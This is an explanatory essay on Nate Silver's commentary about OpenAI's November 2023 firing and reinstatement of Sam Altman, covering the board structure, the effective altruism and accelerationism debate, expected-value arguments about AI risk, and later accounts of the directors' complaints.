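# Nate Silver on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

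## The firing and return of Sam Altman, as the public saw it in November 2023

Nate Silver is an American election forecaster and former professional poker player who founded the website FiveThirtyEight and writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. Silver was then writing *On the Edge* (2024), a book about people who take large risks for a living, and he interviewed Altman for it. Confino (2024) reported in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Silver counts himself a member of "the River", his name for analytical, competitive risk-takers such as poker players, venture capitalists and startup founders.

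### A nonprofit board above a company with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can reason as well as a person, benefits all of humanity. According to Casey Newton's *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer, the founders also considered a government project and an ordinary startup, but rejected the startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to control such a powerful technology. They set out to raise $1 billion, but within four years they had found that even this would not pay for the computing power they needed.

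In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company underneath its nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold a financial stake, but their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, which sets out the mission, came before their own returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission.

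The directors' duty was thus to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", in the words of Raconteur, and they could remove the chief executive if they feared that the company was straying from its mission. They could even halt its work on AGI. Newton had asked one of them, Helen Toner, about that power on stage less than two months before the crisis, and she avoided the question. Microsoft had much less formal say. It had put more than $10 billion into OpenAI for a 49 percent stake and had no seat on the parent's board, according to The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023). (This arrangement no longer exists. Since October 2025 a public benefit corporation has taken the place of the capped-profit company, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.)

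On paper, the board could dismiss Altman without asking the company's investors. But it had no comparable power over the employees and capital that made the company worth controlling. The employees could leave, and OpenAI, still far from profitable, depended on Microsoft for money and hardware.

The board had also shrunk, from eight members in March 2019 to six in November 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was among those who left, in March 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed one insider to form a majority against Altman, and Sutskever joined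 them.

Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI. Newton mentioned no ties to effective altruism for D'Angelo or Sutskever.

### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday 17 November the four directors fired Altman on a video call. Brockman, his longtime ally, was absent, as Quillette (2023) recounted. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement that day, the board wrote that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The board gave no example and did not accuse Altman of neglecting safety or moving too fast. It restated its commitment to the mission and appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It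 also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours.

Investors spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. Microsoft had heard of it only minutes before Altman did. By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, but that night the directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new chief executive. In a memo to staff they stood by the firing and again cited Altman's lack of transparency toward them. But Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023) quotes Shear's first public message, in which he wrote that the removal "has been handled very badly". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, which also promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

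That offer made it less risky for the staff to revolt. On Monday morning around 500 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and by the afternoon more than 700 had signed, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day the number was 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that they appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. They added that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

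The signers surprisingly included Murati, whom the board had chosen three days earlier to replace Altman, and Sutskever, whose vote the board had needed to fire him. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", Sutskever wrote on X. People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides.

The signatures of 97 percent of employees were overwhelming evidence that the board could not run OpenAI without Altman, but much weaker evidence that the board had been wrong about him. The employees themselves complained that nobody had shown them the grounds for the decision. They also had a job offer in hand and money at stake in a company that investors valued at up to $90 billion. In the letter's most damaging line, they wrote that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent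 with the mission". The public heard this remark from the board's opponents, without its context, and many readers took it for fanaticism. Yet it was close to the terms every investor had signed in 2019, which allowed the mission to come first even if investors lost their whole investment.

The three remaining rebels, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, held out through Monday while venture capitalists looked into legal action. Late on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. Gordon (2023) reports in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that the new initial board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only holdover. Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days,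 wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his board seat, and one of the four people who had voted Altman out stayed on the board. A person with knowledge of the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that an independent investigation into Altman and the events around his firing would go ahead. In messages to staff at the end of the month, Altman and Taylor confirmed the investigation and announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman also told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

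### Why it looked like a war between two movements

On Monday, Newton asked the question that most people following the story had: "why, exactly, did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman?" The directors would not elaborate, and many commentators attributed the firing to a quarrel already well known in Silicon Valley.

They put the effective altruists on one side of it. The movement's core idea was to bring rigor to philanthropy, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. But its donors were among the early funders of research on the long-term consequences of AI, well before ChatGPT. They feared that advances in AI would speed up further advances and produce a machine far more capable than people before anyone had prepared for it. The movement also had a bad reputation by 2023. One of its best-known followers, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set out to get rich as fast as possible to give the money away,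 and had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, of billions of dollars.

The opposing view was accelerationism, which holds that developers should build AI as fast as possible, either because its benefits outweigh its risks or because the risks are small. Its online adherents called themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, and The Peak described their philosophy as the mirror image of effective altruism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was their most prominent champion. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* called the two camps "doomers" and "boomers" and described the events at OpenAI as the most dramatic sign yet of the divide between them.

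These labels are less precise than they seem. Sutskever apparently feared an AI catastrophe without being an effective altruist, and an executive can want to ship products quickly without being an accelerationist.

Still, observers had reasons to read the firing this way. Two of the four directors came from effective altruism. After the firing, Sutskever suggested at an all-hands meeting that the board had needed to act if OpenAI's AGI was to benefit everyone, and some employees took him to mean that Altman was going too fast. Shear's arrival also seemed to fit. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) pointed out that he shared some of the directors' fears about AI, and suggested that effective altruist ideals may have influenced the decision to fire Altman.

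Reporters with sources inside OpenAI described a division there. Goudarzi's *A tale of two camps* (2023) quotes Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who called the dismissal the culmination of a struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes", one eager to commercialize and the other afraid of an existential risk. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist whose account KRDO carried, heard from her sources that tension between Altman's speed and the board's caution was a key factor. The Daily Beast noted that Swisher also described the factions as "profit versus nonprofit", which is a dispute about OpenAI's purpose. It overlaps with the dispute between effective altruists and accelerationists, but a person could side with the nonprofit without belonging to either movement.

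There was contrary evidence too, and much of it was public by Monday. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told employees on Saturday that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, but resulted from "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not a director, so his account was secondhand. Shear had better access because he had asked about the reasons before he took the job. He said that "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models, which is hard to reconcile with a board determined to stop them. But Shear ruled out only a specific disagreement on safety. The directors could still have distrusted Altman in general and thought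 that such distrust mattered more at a company building AGI than elsewhere.

The vote also did not fit well with what Quillette called the "more lurid accounts", in which the effective altruism "tribe" had used a 4–2 majority to throw the accelerationists out. Only two of the four had known ties to the movement, and they could not have acted without D'Angelo and Sutskever. Altman did not fit the accelerationist label well either. He had told Congress in May that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and had asked for regulation, even as he pushed OpenAI to build more powerful models and sell more products. Newton thought the board might have had a more ordinary grievance. Altman was raising a venture fund, had launched a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's eyeballs, and was seeking billions of dollars for a company to make AI chips. Newton wrote that for the head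 of a nonprofit committed to cautious development, the conflict of interest in the chip company "seems obvious", even setting aside what Altman had told the board about it.

From Tuesday the press reported a more concrete explanation for the firing. Toner had written an academic paper that Altman considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, and he had reportedly confronted her about it and then tried to remove her from the board. According to these reports, Toner and Sutskever took the attempt as evidence that he did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), which summed up the reporting on 30 November, treated the clash as personal politics and as a small version of the larger argument over AI. It can be read more simply as a fight for control of an evenly divided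 board. Reuters reported another possible cause, a research advance called Q* that could reportedly do basic math, but other sources soon doubted that it was connected to the firing.

The person who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer said the directors had slowly lost trust in Altman, but did not point to any serious wrongdoing. On 23 November the Associated Press' *Why Sam Altman’s removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023) still called his exit "mostly unexplained". A week later the directors still had not given the public an example of the lack of candor they had alleged.

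## Silver's remarks on the crisis and the two sides he describes

Silver had interviewed Altman in mid-2022 and had talked to many effective altruists for his book, so he was well placed to judge whether the firing came from a conflict between effective altruists and accelerationists. No comment by Silver on the firing from November or December 2023 is readily available, either on X or in Silver Bulletin.

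Silver's one known direct remark on the crisis outside the book is a brief comment in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization within effective altruism, recorded in early September 2024 and released that October. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that the events were "maybe somewhat incorrectly billed" as an "EA coup" against Altman. He thought press reports, the only sources he cited, pointed to something "more banal", a lack of transparency and internal struggles. This is close to the board's own complaint. He did not call the episode a clash between safety and commercial speed, name any of the directors, or say whether they had been right to fire Altman.

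Silver made this remark in support of a different point. He had been arguing that the people who really run the AI labs may be "the anonymous collective" of engineers, who build the models and could leave, and whose "silent votes" therefore limit what anyone above them can do. The crisis is a good example because the employees' threat to leave brought Altman back, although they made that threat openly. But the engineers' power explains Altman's return much better than it explains why four directors removed him. Silver then partly retracted the point, saying that with so few companies in the race, the actions of one person such as Altman probably matter more than they would in a more open competition.

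### A quarrel inside the River

Silver divides much of the American elite into the River and the Village. The Village is "basically the liberal establishment", meaning academia, media and government, with Harvard and The New York Times as his examples. People in the River like to challenge authority and build explicit models, and they tend to consider a question apart from its context, which Silver calls "decoupling". Wiblin thought their most important trait was deciding which risks to take by expected value (EV), the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

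Silver puts effective altruists in the River, alongside founders, investors and poker players like himself. This puts nearly everyone who mattered in the OpenAI crisis on the same side, including the technology executives, Toner and McCauley. The River's usual opponent is the Village, but hardly anyone from the Village took part until Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the new board. The distinction between River and Village therefore explains little about the firing, and the divisions within the River matter more.

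Silver also doubts that effective altruism is a single faction. In 80,000 Hours he traced it to small networks of people at Oxford, in the San Francisco Bay Area and on the internet, who knew each other but had different goals. Some cared about animal welfare, some cared about prediction markets, and some were "kind of tech accelerationists". He thought the movement had outgrown this arrangement and suggested breaking it up, as the US government did with Standard Oil, perhaps with the people who work on existential risk in one organization and the philanthropists in another. If he is right, a director's background in effective altruism is weak evidence of how they would vote on the speed of AI development.

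### Two questions and four positions

Silver described the disagreement more precisely in his newsletter essay "It's time to come to grips with AI", published on January 27, 2025. He sorts opinion by whether people think AI will be transformative and whether they think it will be good on balance, which gives four positions. People who expect AI to transform the world may think it will do so for the better or for the worse, while those who don't may see it as a useful tool or a harmful nuisance.

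Silver places Altman among those who see profound risks from AI but larger benefits. On this account, Altman differs from the accelerationists who think the risks are small, though both want to build the technology. He is also closer to the effective altruists than the talk of a coup implied, since they agree that the risks are profound but disagree about whether the benefits are worth them. Silver holds that effective altruists and accelerationists share premises too. Both answer yes to his first question, unlike people who think ChatGPT is a toy.

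Such people were the essay's real target. Silver (2025) explained in *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* that his point was that even at the 10th percentile of reasonable expectations, AI would matter far more than the "chatbot" its critics dismiss. He was thinking of the political left in particular. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a later conversation with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Silver (2026) recalled telling the left that the tools do interesting things and that AI gave it an opportunity to make its case about oligarchy and corporations. He did not write the essay to explain the OpenAI crisis, so applying its four positions to the board is an inference.

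Silver is neither a doomer nor an accelerationist. His p(doom), the probability he gives to AI destroying civilization or leaving it in a dystopia, is in line with the 5 to 10 percent that he calls the expert consensus. Wiblin had earlier put Silver's estimate at 2 to 20 percent, and Silver did not object. Silver is also unsure how much AI will change the world. About a year after the book came out, he gave rough odds in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He saw a 25 percent chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon, a 25 percent chance that it does so one to three decades out, and a 50 percent chance that it is more important than the internet or the automobile but does not fundamentally reshape human dynamics across a broad range of fields. At the end of 2025 he conceded that the January essay read as "slightly too confident", because he had come to expect somewhat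 slower progress.

His views on policy are just as mixed. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be selfish for people who live well in rich countries to stop AI for decades. He might agree to it if every country had Norway's standard of living, but the world is far from that. He accepted that shorter pauses could be reasonable, and thought it mattered whether people would get another chance to decide ten years later. Both an effective altruist worried about extinction and a cautious executive at an AI company could accept much of this.

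### How expected value can support either side

According to Silver, Altman openly uses expected value. In 2022 Altman told Silver that AI could go catastrophically wrong, but that he thought it was worth the risk because he expected it to end global poverty and extend human lifespans. Effective altruists worried about AI often use the same method and conclude that the risk is too high.

Two people who both maximize expected value can agree on the benefits of a powerful AI system and the probability of catastrophe, yet disagree about whether to build it because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Silver's, that building the system has a 95 percent chance of gaining 10 units of human welfare and a 5 percent chance of losing 100. The expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, so a person who accepts these numbers builds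 it. A person who puts the loss at 1,000, perhaps because human extinction would also prevent all future generations, gets 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 and refuses. The break-even point is a loss of 190.

The result also depends on the probability of catastrophe. With the loss back at 100, a 10 percent chance gives 9 − 10, or −1. The bet can therefore be good or bad within the range that Silver calls the expert consensus.

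Silver told 80,000 Hours, however, that the rational course is to maximize expected return while keeping the risk of ruin very low, as gamblers must if they want to keep playing. His example of someone who ignored this was Bankman-Fried, who had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would repeatedly press a button with a 50 percent chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making it slightly more than twice as good. Each press has a positive expected value, but after ten presses the chance that the world still exists is less than one in a thousand.

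Silver did not think Altman would accept such a bet at 50–50, but one of his sources said that Altman might at 90–10. This looks reckless by Silver's own rule. A 10 percent risk of ruin is not very low, and a civilization seems to deserve at least as much protection as a gambler's bankroll. Even Silver's own p(doom) seems too high to meet the rule. He did not press the point in 2024, perhaps because he doubted that AI would advance fast enough to force a single irreversible choice.

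By 2026 Silver was less patient with the bet. He mocked the AI labs' "90-10 gamble", in which they risk destroying everything of value for a utopia where nobody has to work, and said with an expletive that he did not want the utopia. He preferred the AI he already had, which found bugs in his forecasting models at two in the morning. His objection concerns the size of the gain. If the gain in the example falls from 10 to 3, even a 5 percent chance of losing 100 makes the bet a bad one, with an expected value of 2.85 − 5, or −2.15. Sun objected instead that Silicon Valley makes the bet and imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it. Expected value cannot settle that objection because the calculation does not include consent.

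Silver's politics may make him receptive to it. In July 2024, when Cowen asked him about a ban on sports betting, he called himself "more of a libertarian than a strict utilitarian" (Conversations with Tyler, *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, 2024).

### Too trusting, with too little at stake

Silver thinks effective altruists are intelligent and sincerely unselfish, and he told Wiblin that their giving does a great deal of good. But he argued in 80,000 Hours that they have less "skin in the game" than poker players and traders, who lose money when their models are wrong, and so may learn less about the limits of their own models. He also found them "a little bit too trusting", and said that people who will not defend their own turf get "hoodwinked or trampled over". His main evidence was Bankman-Fried, who had said publicly that he was willing to risk ruin, and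 whose former colleagues at his trading firm, Alameda, were unhappy with him. Silver responded to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the fraud by saying that a movement devoted to assessing risk should have assessed the risks inside itself.

Silver said this about Bankman-Fried and the movement in general, and did not apply it to OpenAI's board. It fits the board only partly, because although some directors had little at stake, OpenAI had designed the board that way. The weakness is not unique to effective altruists either. In the same interview, Silver said that the top venture capital firms spread their money so widely that almost every fund makes a profit, while founders can lose a decade of work. Andreessen, an accelerationist, had given him some of the data.

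The charge of excessive trust fits even less well, since the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him. They may have trusted him for too long before that, but they had good reason to, as a commenter argued under Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* (2023), a blog post on the facts of the first weekend. Altman had helped build the structure that allowed the board to dismiss him. This was strong evidence of good faith because it put his own position at risk, so the directors were slow to see that he might have changed his mind about the structure.

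Silver's remarks on game theory suggest a more damaging criticism of the directors. He complained that people often treat everyone else "like non-player characters", figures in a video game who never respond to what the player does. His example was the Democrats, who projected a lasting majority and forgot that Republicans could adapt. The directors appear to have made a similar mistake. They had the votes to remove Altman, but no adequate answer when Microsoft offered his employees jobs. Silver has not applied this argument to them himself, though it fits his remark about the engineers.

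Silver's own trust in Altman looks open to criticism here. He told 80,000 Hours that Altman's posts on Twitter were "a little too candid" for the head of such a large company, and that this made him trust Altman more. He also agreed with Wiblin's argument that Altman differed from Bankman-Fried because he had openly said that AI could kill everyone, which gave other people the chance to intervene. Yet the board was the body best placed to intervene at OpenAI, and its stated complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. A chief executive can be frank with the public about the dangers of AI and still mislead the directors about the company's business. By 2026 Silver attributed some of the posts to more practical motives. He said Altman "used to be more acceleration-pilled on Twitter" and had been trying to win over opinion inside the labs while competing with rivals for talent.

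### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes its dangers very seriously, had argued in November 2023 that the crisis was a fight for control of OpenAI and not purely a case of doomers against accelerationists. He thought Altman had started the fight by trying to remove Toner from the board. As he described the two sides, Altman wanted to build and ship products quickly, but had also signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The outside directors wanted more caution, but accepted that OpenAI had to sell products to raise money. Mowshowitz sympathized with the board and admitted that he did not know its motives, so his account of who started the fight is an interpretation. His description of the two sides is easier to defend, because it depends largely on what Altman had said and signed in public.

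Silver's four positions already account for part of this. Unlike the two-sided story, they include people who take the risks of AI seriously and build it anyway. Under them, Altman and the directors could also agree that AI would be transformative and dangerous but disagree about whether the benefits justified OpenAI's pace.

The two questions are about AI, so they cannot represent the fight for control. A director could give the same answers as Altman to both and still vote to fire him for misleading the board. Silver's brief remark about transparency and internal struggles is more useful than his essay for that part of Mowshowitz's objection.

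However, calling the affair banal may go too far. The commenter under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed Toner in a Slack channel about two days before the firing. Sutskever was in the channel and saw them say that the real problem was effective altruism, and that OpenAI needed to end its associations with the movement. A jury had just convicted Bankman-Fried, and links to his movement had become embarrassing. If the report is accurate, effective altruism did play a part in the crisis, but partly as a liability that executives wanted to shed, which is nearly the opposite of an "EA coup".

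## Altman and the board in On the Edge, and what later evidence shows

In *On the Edge*, Silver presents Altman as making a very high-stakes gamble on AI. In discussing the book, Silver and his reviewers have said much less about Altman's dismissal. Confino, who wrote about the book for Fortune in August 2024, used the text and a conversation with Silver to describe Altman's appetite for risk, but did not mention that OpenAI's board had fired Altman nine months earlier.

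### Whom Silver interviewed, and when

The fullest list of Silver's sources on AI is in Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2024). The six are Altman; an OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress; Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz thought these sources were excellent. He also talked to Silver, though Silver did not quote him.

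The list covers a good range of people on AI risk in general, from Altman to Yudkowsky, but a poor range on the argument inside OpenAI. The two people from the company are its chief executive and a member of its staff, and the list includes none of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. Mowshowitz may not have named everyone, but nothing Silver has said in interviews suggests that he spoke to any of those directors.

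Silver interviewed Altman in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out and well over a year before the firing. He told 80,000 Hours that this turned out to be a good time, because Altman already knew how much progress his models were making but was not yet so famous, and so was "a little bit more unguarded". But most of the conduct that the directors later complained about had not happened yet. However frank Altman seemed, Silver could learn little from the interview about how Altman dealt with his board in 2023.

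Silver was in a much better position to judge Bankman-Fried than Altman. He spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, and could compare those conversations with the trial evidence, some of which contradicted what Bankman-Fried had told him. He has not described a similar series of conversations with Altman.

### A gambler with his foot on the accelerator

Silver portrays Altman as believing that the benefits of AI are too large not to gamble on. In the passages that Confino quotes, Altman is "flooring the accelerator" and dismisses pessimists as wanting to be pessimistic "because it makes them cool". By 2024 Altman was reportedly seeking $7 trillion to make AI chips. Silver did not take the figure literally, calling it "another kind of trollish statement". He put Altman "very much in that troll camp", meaning people who say outlandish things to get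 a reaction, and said he found Altman's posts funny.

That judgment fits awkwardly with what Silver told 80,000 Hours a few weeks later, that Altman's excessive candor on Twitter made him trust Altman more. A person can be candid on some days and trollish on others, but readers then have to know which posts are candid, and the posts are weak evidence of honesty either way.

In the book, Silver calls it "ignorant" to dismiss the pessimists' concerns, and he does not share Altman's contempt for them. Yet he is sympathetic to the gamble on AI. According to Mowshowitz, Silver accepts that the existential risk is real if AI keeps advancing, but argues that stopping now would be too damaging, and writes at length about the danger of technological stagnation. Mowshowitz found this position "incomplete but eminently reasonable".

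Silver also asks what would happen if somebody like Bankman-Fried had a "potentially civilization-altering technology like AI" in his hands. OpenAI's founders had already set up one safeguard against this, a board that could dismiss the chief executive.

### The comparison with Bankman-Fried

Altman and Bankman-Fried both reason explicitly about expected value, and both ran companies whose failure would hurt people who had not chosen the risk. Silver thinks the two are otherwise mostly different, first of all in competence. He told Confino that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk assessment" and could not recognize that Bitcoin might go down. Bankman-Fried misjudged the odds even after his arrest. Some months before the trial, Silver asked him whether he would accept a plea deal with two years in prison, and he said he would have to think about it. He then insisted on testifying, which Silver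 believes added 10 or 15 years to his sentence.

A second difference is how much each man values additional wealth. Bankman-Fried claimed that his second $100 billion would be worth as much to him as his first, because he meant to give it away or spend it on enormous ambitions. Silver guessed that for someone already as rich as Altman, ten times as much money might raise personal well-being by a factor of only 1.05. If every dollar counts equally, a coin flip that either multiplies a fortune by ten or destroys it is worth 0.5 × 10, or five times the present fortune, and Bankman-Fried should accept it. A gambler who cares about his own well-being, and whose well-being would fall to zero if he were ruined, should refuse, because the flip is worth only 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.525 of his present well-being.

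This is a good reason to expect Altman to be careful with his own money. It is a much weaker reason to expect him to be careful with AI, because the gains he cites there, such as the end of global poverty, go to other people and don't necessarily shrink in value in the same way. Silver also mentioned that Altman had said he values friends and family far above strangers. No strict utilitarian could say this, and it made Silver more inclined to trust him.

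Wiblin added that FTX's depositors bore the losses from Bankman-Fried's secret bets but stood to gain nothing if the bets paid off, whereas everyone would benefit if AI went well. This is a fair point about who gains, but, as Sun's later objection implies, people who would benefit from a bet have not necessarily agreed to it.

The comparison fails as a guide to the crisis in two respects. First, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from customers, and OpenAI's directors accused Altman of nothing like that. Second, FTX and OpenAI differed in oversight. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that many of its companies had never held a board meeting. OpenAI had a board with legal power over Altman, so the useful question about him was how he treated it. Comparing the two men as judges of odds leaves that question out.

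Silver could have judged Altman by a better test, the complaints of close colleagues. He counts the unhappiness of Bankman-Fried's former colleagues at Alameda among the signs that effective altruists missed. Silver said that one of them, the co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, quit because she thought Bankman-Fried was a liability. Altman's colleagues had also complained, and by the same standard their complaints were a warning.

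### Mowshowitz's charge that Silver took Altman's side

Mowshowitz reviewed *On the Edge* in four parts and thought highly of much of it. He found no errors in the chapters on gambling, which he knew best. But the parts on OpenAI's history disappointed him, and he wrote that they "reflect Silver essentially buying Altman's party line".

In the opening part of the review, Mowshowitz does not say which statements he means, and he leaves his corrections for the last part. His posts from November 2023 suggest what he disputes. He held then that Altman had started the fight by trying to remove Toner, so he would presumably object to any history in which the directors attacked a chief executive who had not provoked them. His criticism of the neighboring chapters on Silicon Valley would also explain the fault. He thinks Silver accepts too much of the story that insiders pitch to outsiders, and credits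 the insiders with more of a good gambler's virtues than they have. Mowshowitz writes that people in the Valley expect "a certain amount of lying, or at least selective presentation".

The list of interviewees makes the charge plausible. But Mowshowitz is not a neutral judge, since he had sympathized with the board from the start. Silver's remark to 80,000 Hours about a lack of transparency, made shortly before the review appeared, also does not follow Altman's line at all. Silver is not known to have replied to the review.

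### What the directors had against Altman

Toner gave the first detailed account by a director in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. A year later, the journalists Keach Hagey and Karen Hao published books on OpenAI, *The Optimist* and *Empire of AI* respectively. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the books together show Altman as a leader with a habit of dishonesty and manipulation who was "savvy enough to never leave a fully-smoking gun on the table". Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* called Hagey's book the most thorough explanation to date. Al-Sibai reported in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey had interviewed dozens of insiders. Many of them had taken sides, but their accounts agree on much of what happened.

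Nearly every complaint was about honesty. What varied was the subject on which Altman had allegedly misled people.

Safety procedures were one such subject. In Hagey's best example, from the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the board that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also recounts this episode. The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release, which Altman had not told them, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). Toner said that on multiple occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

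The directors' complaint about these incidents was that they could not rely on what Altman told them about the checks on GPT-4, not that the model was too dangerous to release. This is consistent with Shear's statement that the board did not fire Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

Control of the board was also at issue. According to Hagey, after Toner published the paper that annoyed Altman, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. Toner's seat mattered because without her the board would have had five members, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two, as long as Sutskever stayed loyal. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out at the time that Altman could have used this temporary majority to appoint new directors who agreed with him and make it permanent (comment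 reproduced in Willison, 2023). Gwern was inferring Altman's purpose from the votes. But the directors could also work out the votes, and they had been unable to agree on new members for months.

The evidence that the board acted because OpenAI was moving too fast is weaker. Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. ChatGPT was a commercial product, but her complaint was again that nobody had told them. Hao reports that Sutskever did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", a fear about the future that rests more on distrust of Altman than on the pace of OpenAI's work. Toner's complaint about money was also that the board had not been told. She said Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, while presenting himself as a director without a financial interest in the company.

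Murati told the board that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman bypassed her authority, according to TBPN Digest. Sutskever sent Toner documents, in self-destructing emails, that described what he considered Altman's lies and toxic behavior. In October 2025 he testified about them under oath for *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its turn toward profit. In his memo to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #141* that the testimony confirmed that the conflict was mainly about personality and Altman's dishonesty. The testimony also exposed a weakness in the case against Altman, because Sutskever admitted that he had taken much of his material from Murati and had not checked all of it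 with the people involved.

Altman disputes the directors' account. After Toner's interview, he said that he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. OpenAI described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement that brought him no financial benefit, and it transferred the fund to someone else in 2024. In March 2024, Altman said, without naming Toner, that he should have shown more grace and care in a dispute with a former director. None of this answers the charge about the GPT-4 approvals, which is the most specific and the easiest to check against records.

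### Good grounds and a badly run dismissal

The directors who left had made an independent investigation a condition of their departure, and the law firm WilmerHale conducted it. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. According to the announcement, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they removed Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to do so. OpenAI also said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the removal. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

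Readers have to take OpenAI's word for most of this. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow, who had investigated Altman for The New Yorker, reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, he contrasts this with the firm's work on Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The public received only a press release of about 800 words on Altman. Without a written report, outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers examined or how they judged the evidence, so the investigation hardly counts as an exoneration.

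Even going by OpenAI's summary, the board was entitled to fire Altman. A board does not need proof of a crime to dismiss a chief executive, especially when its main duty is to supervise him on behalf of the public. It cannot do that if it cannot believe what he tells it about safety approvals. The individual incidents were small, and a director could reasonably have preferred to warn Altman first. But several people, including the company's chief technology officer, had independently come to distrust him.

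The directors' competence is much harder to defend. In its announcement, OpenAI criticized them for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. That criticism came from the side that had won, which had a motive to fault the board. Sutskever had no such motive, and he also testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He said he had not expected the employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Three days after the firing, almost all of them were threatening to leave.

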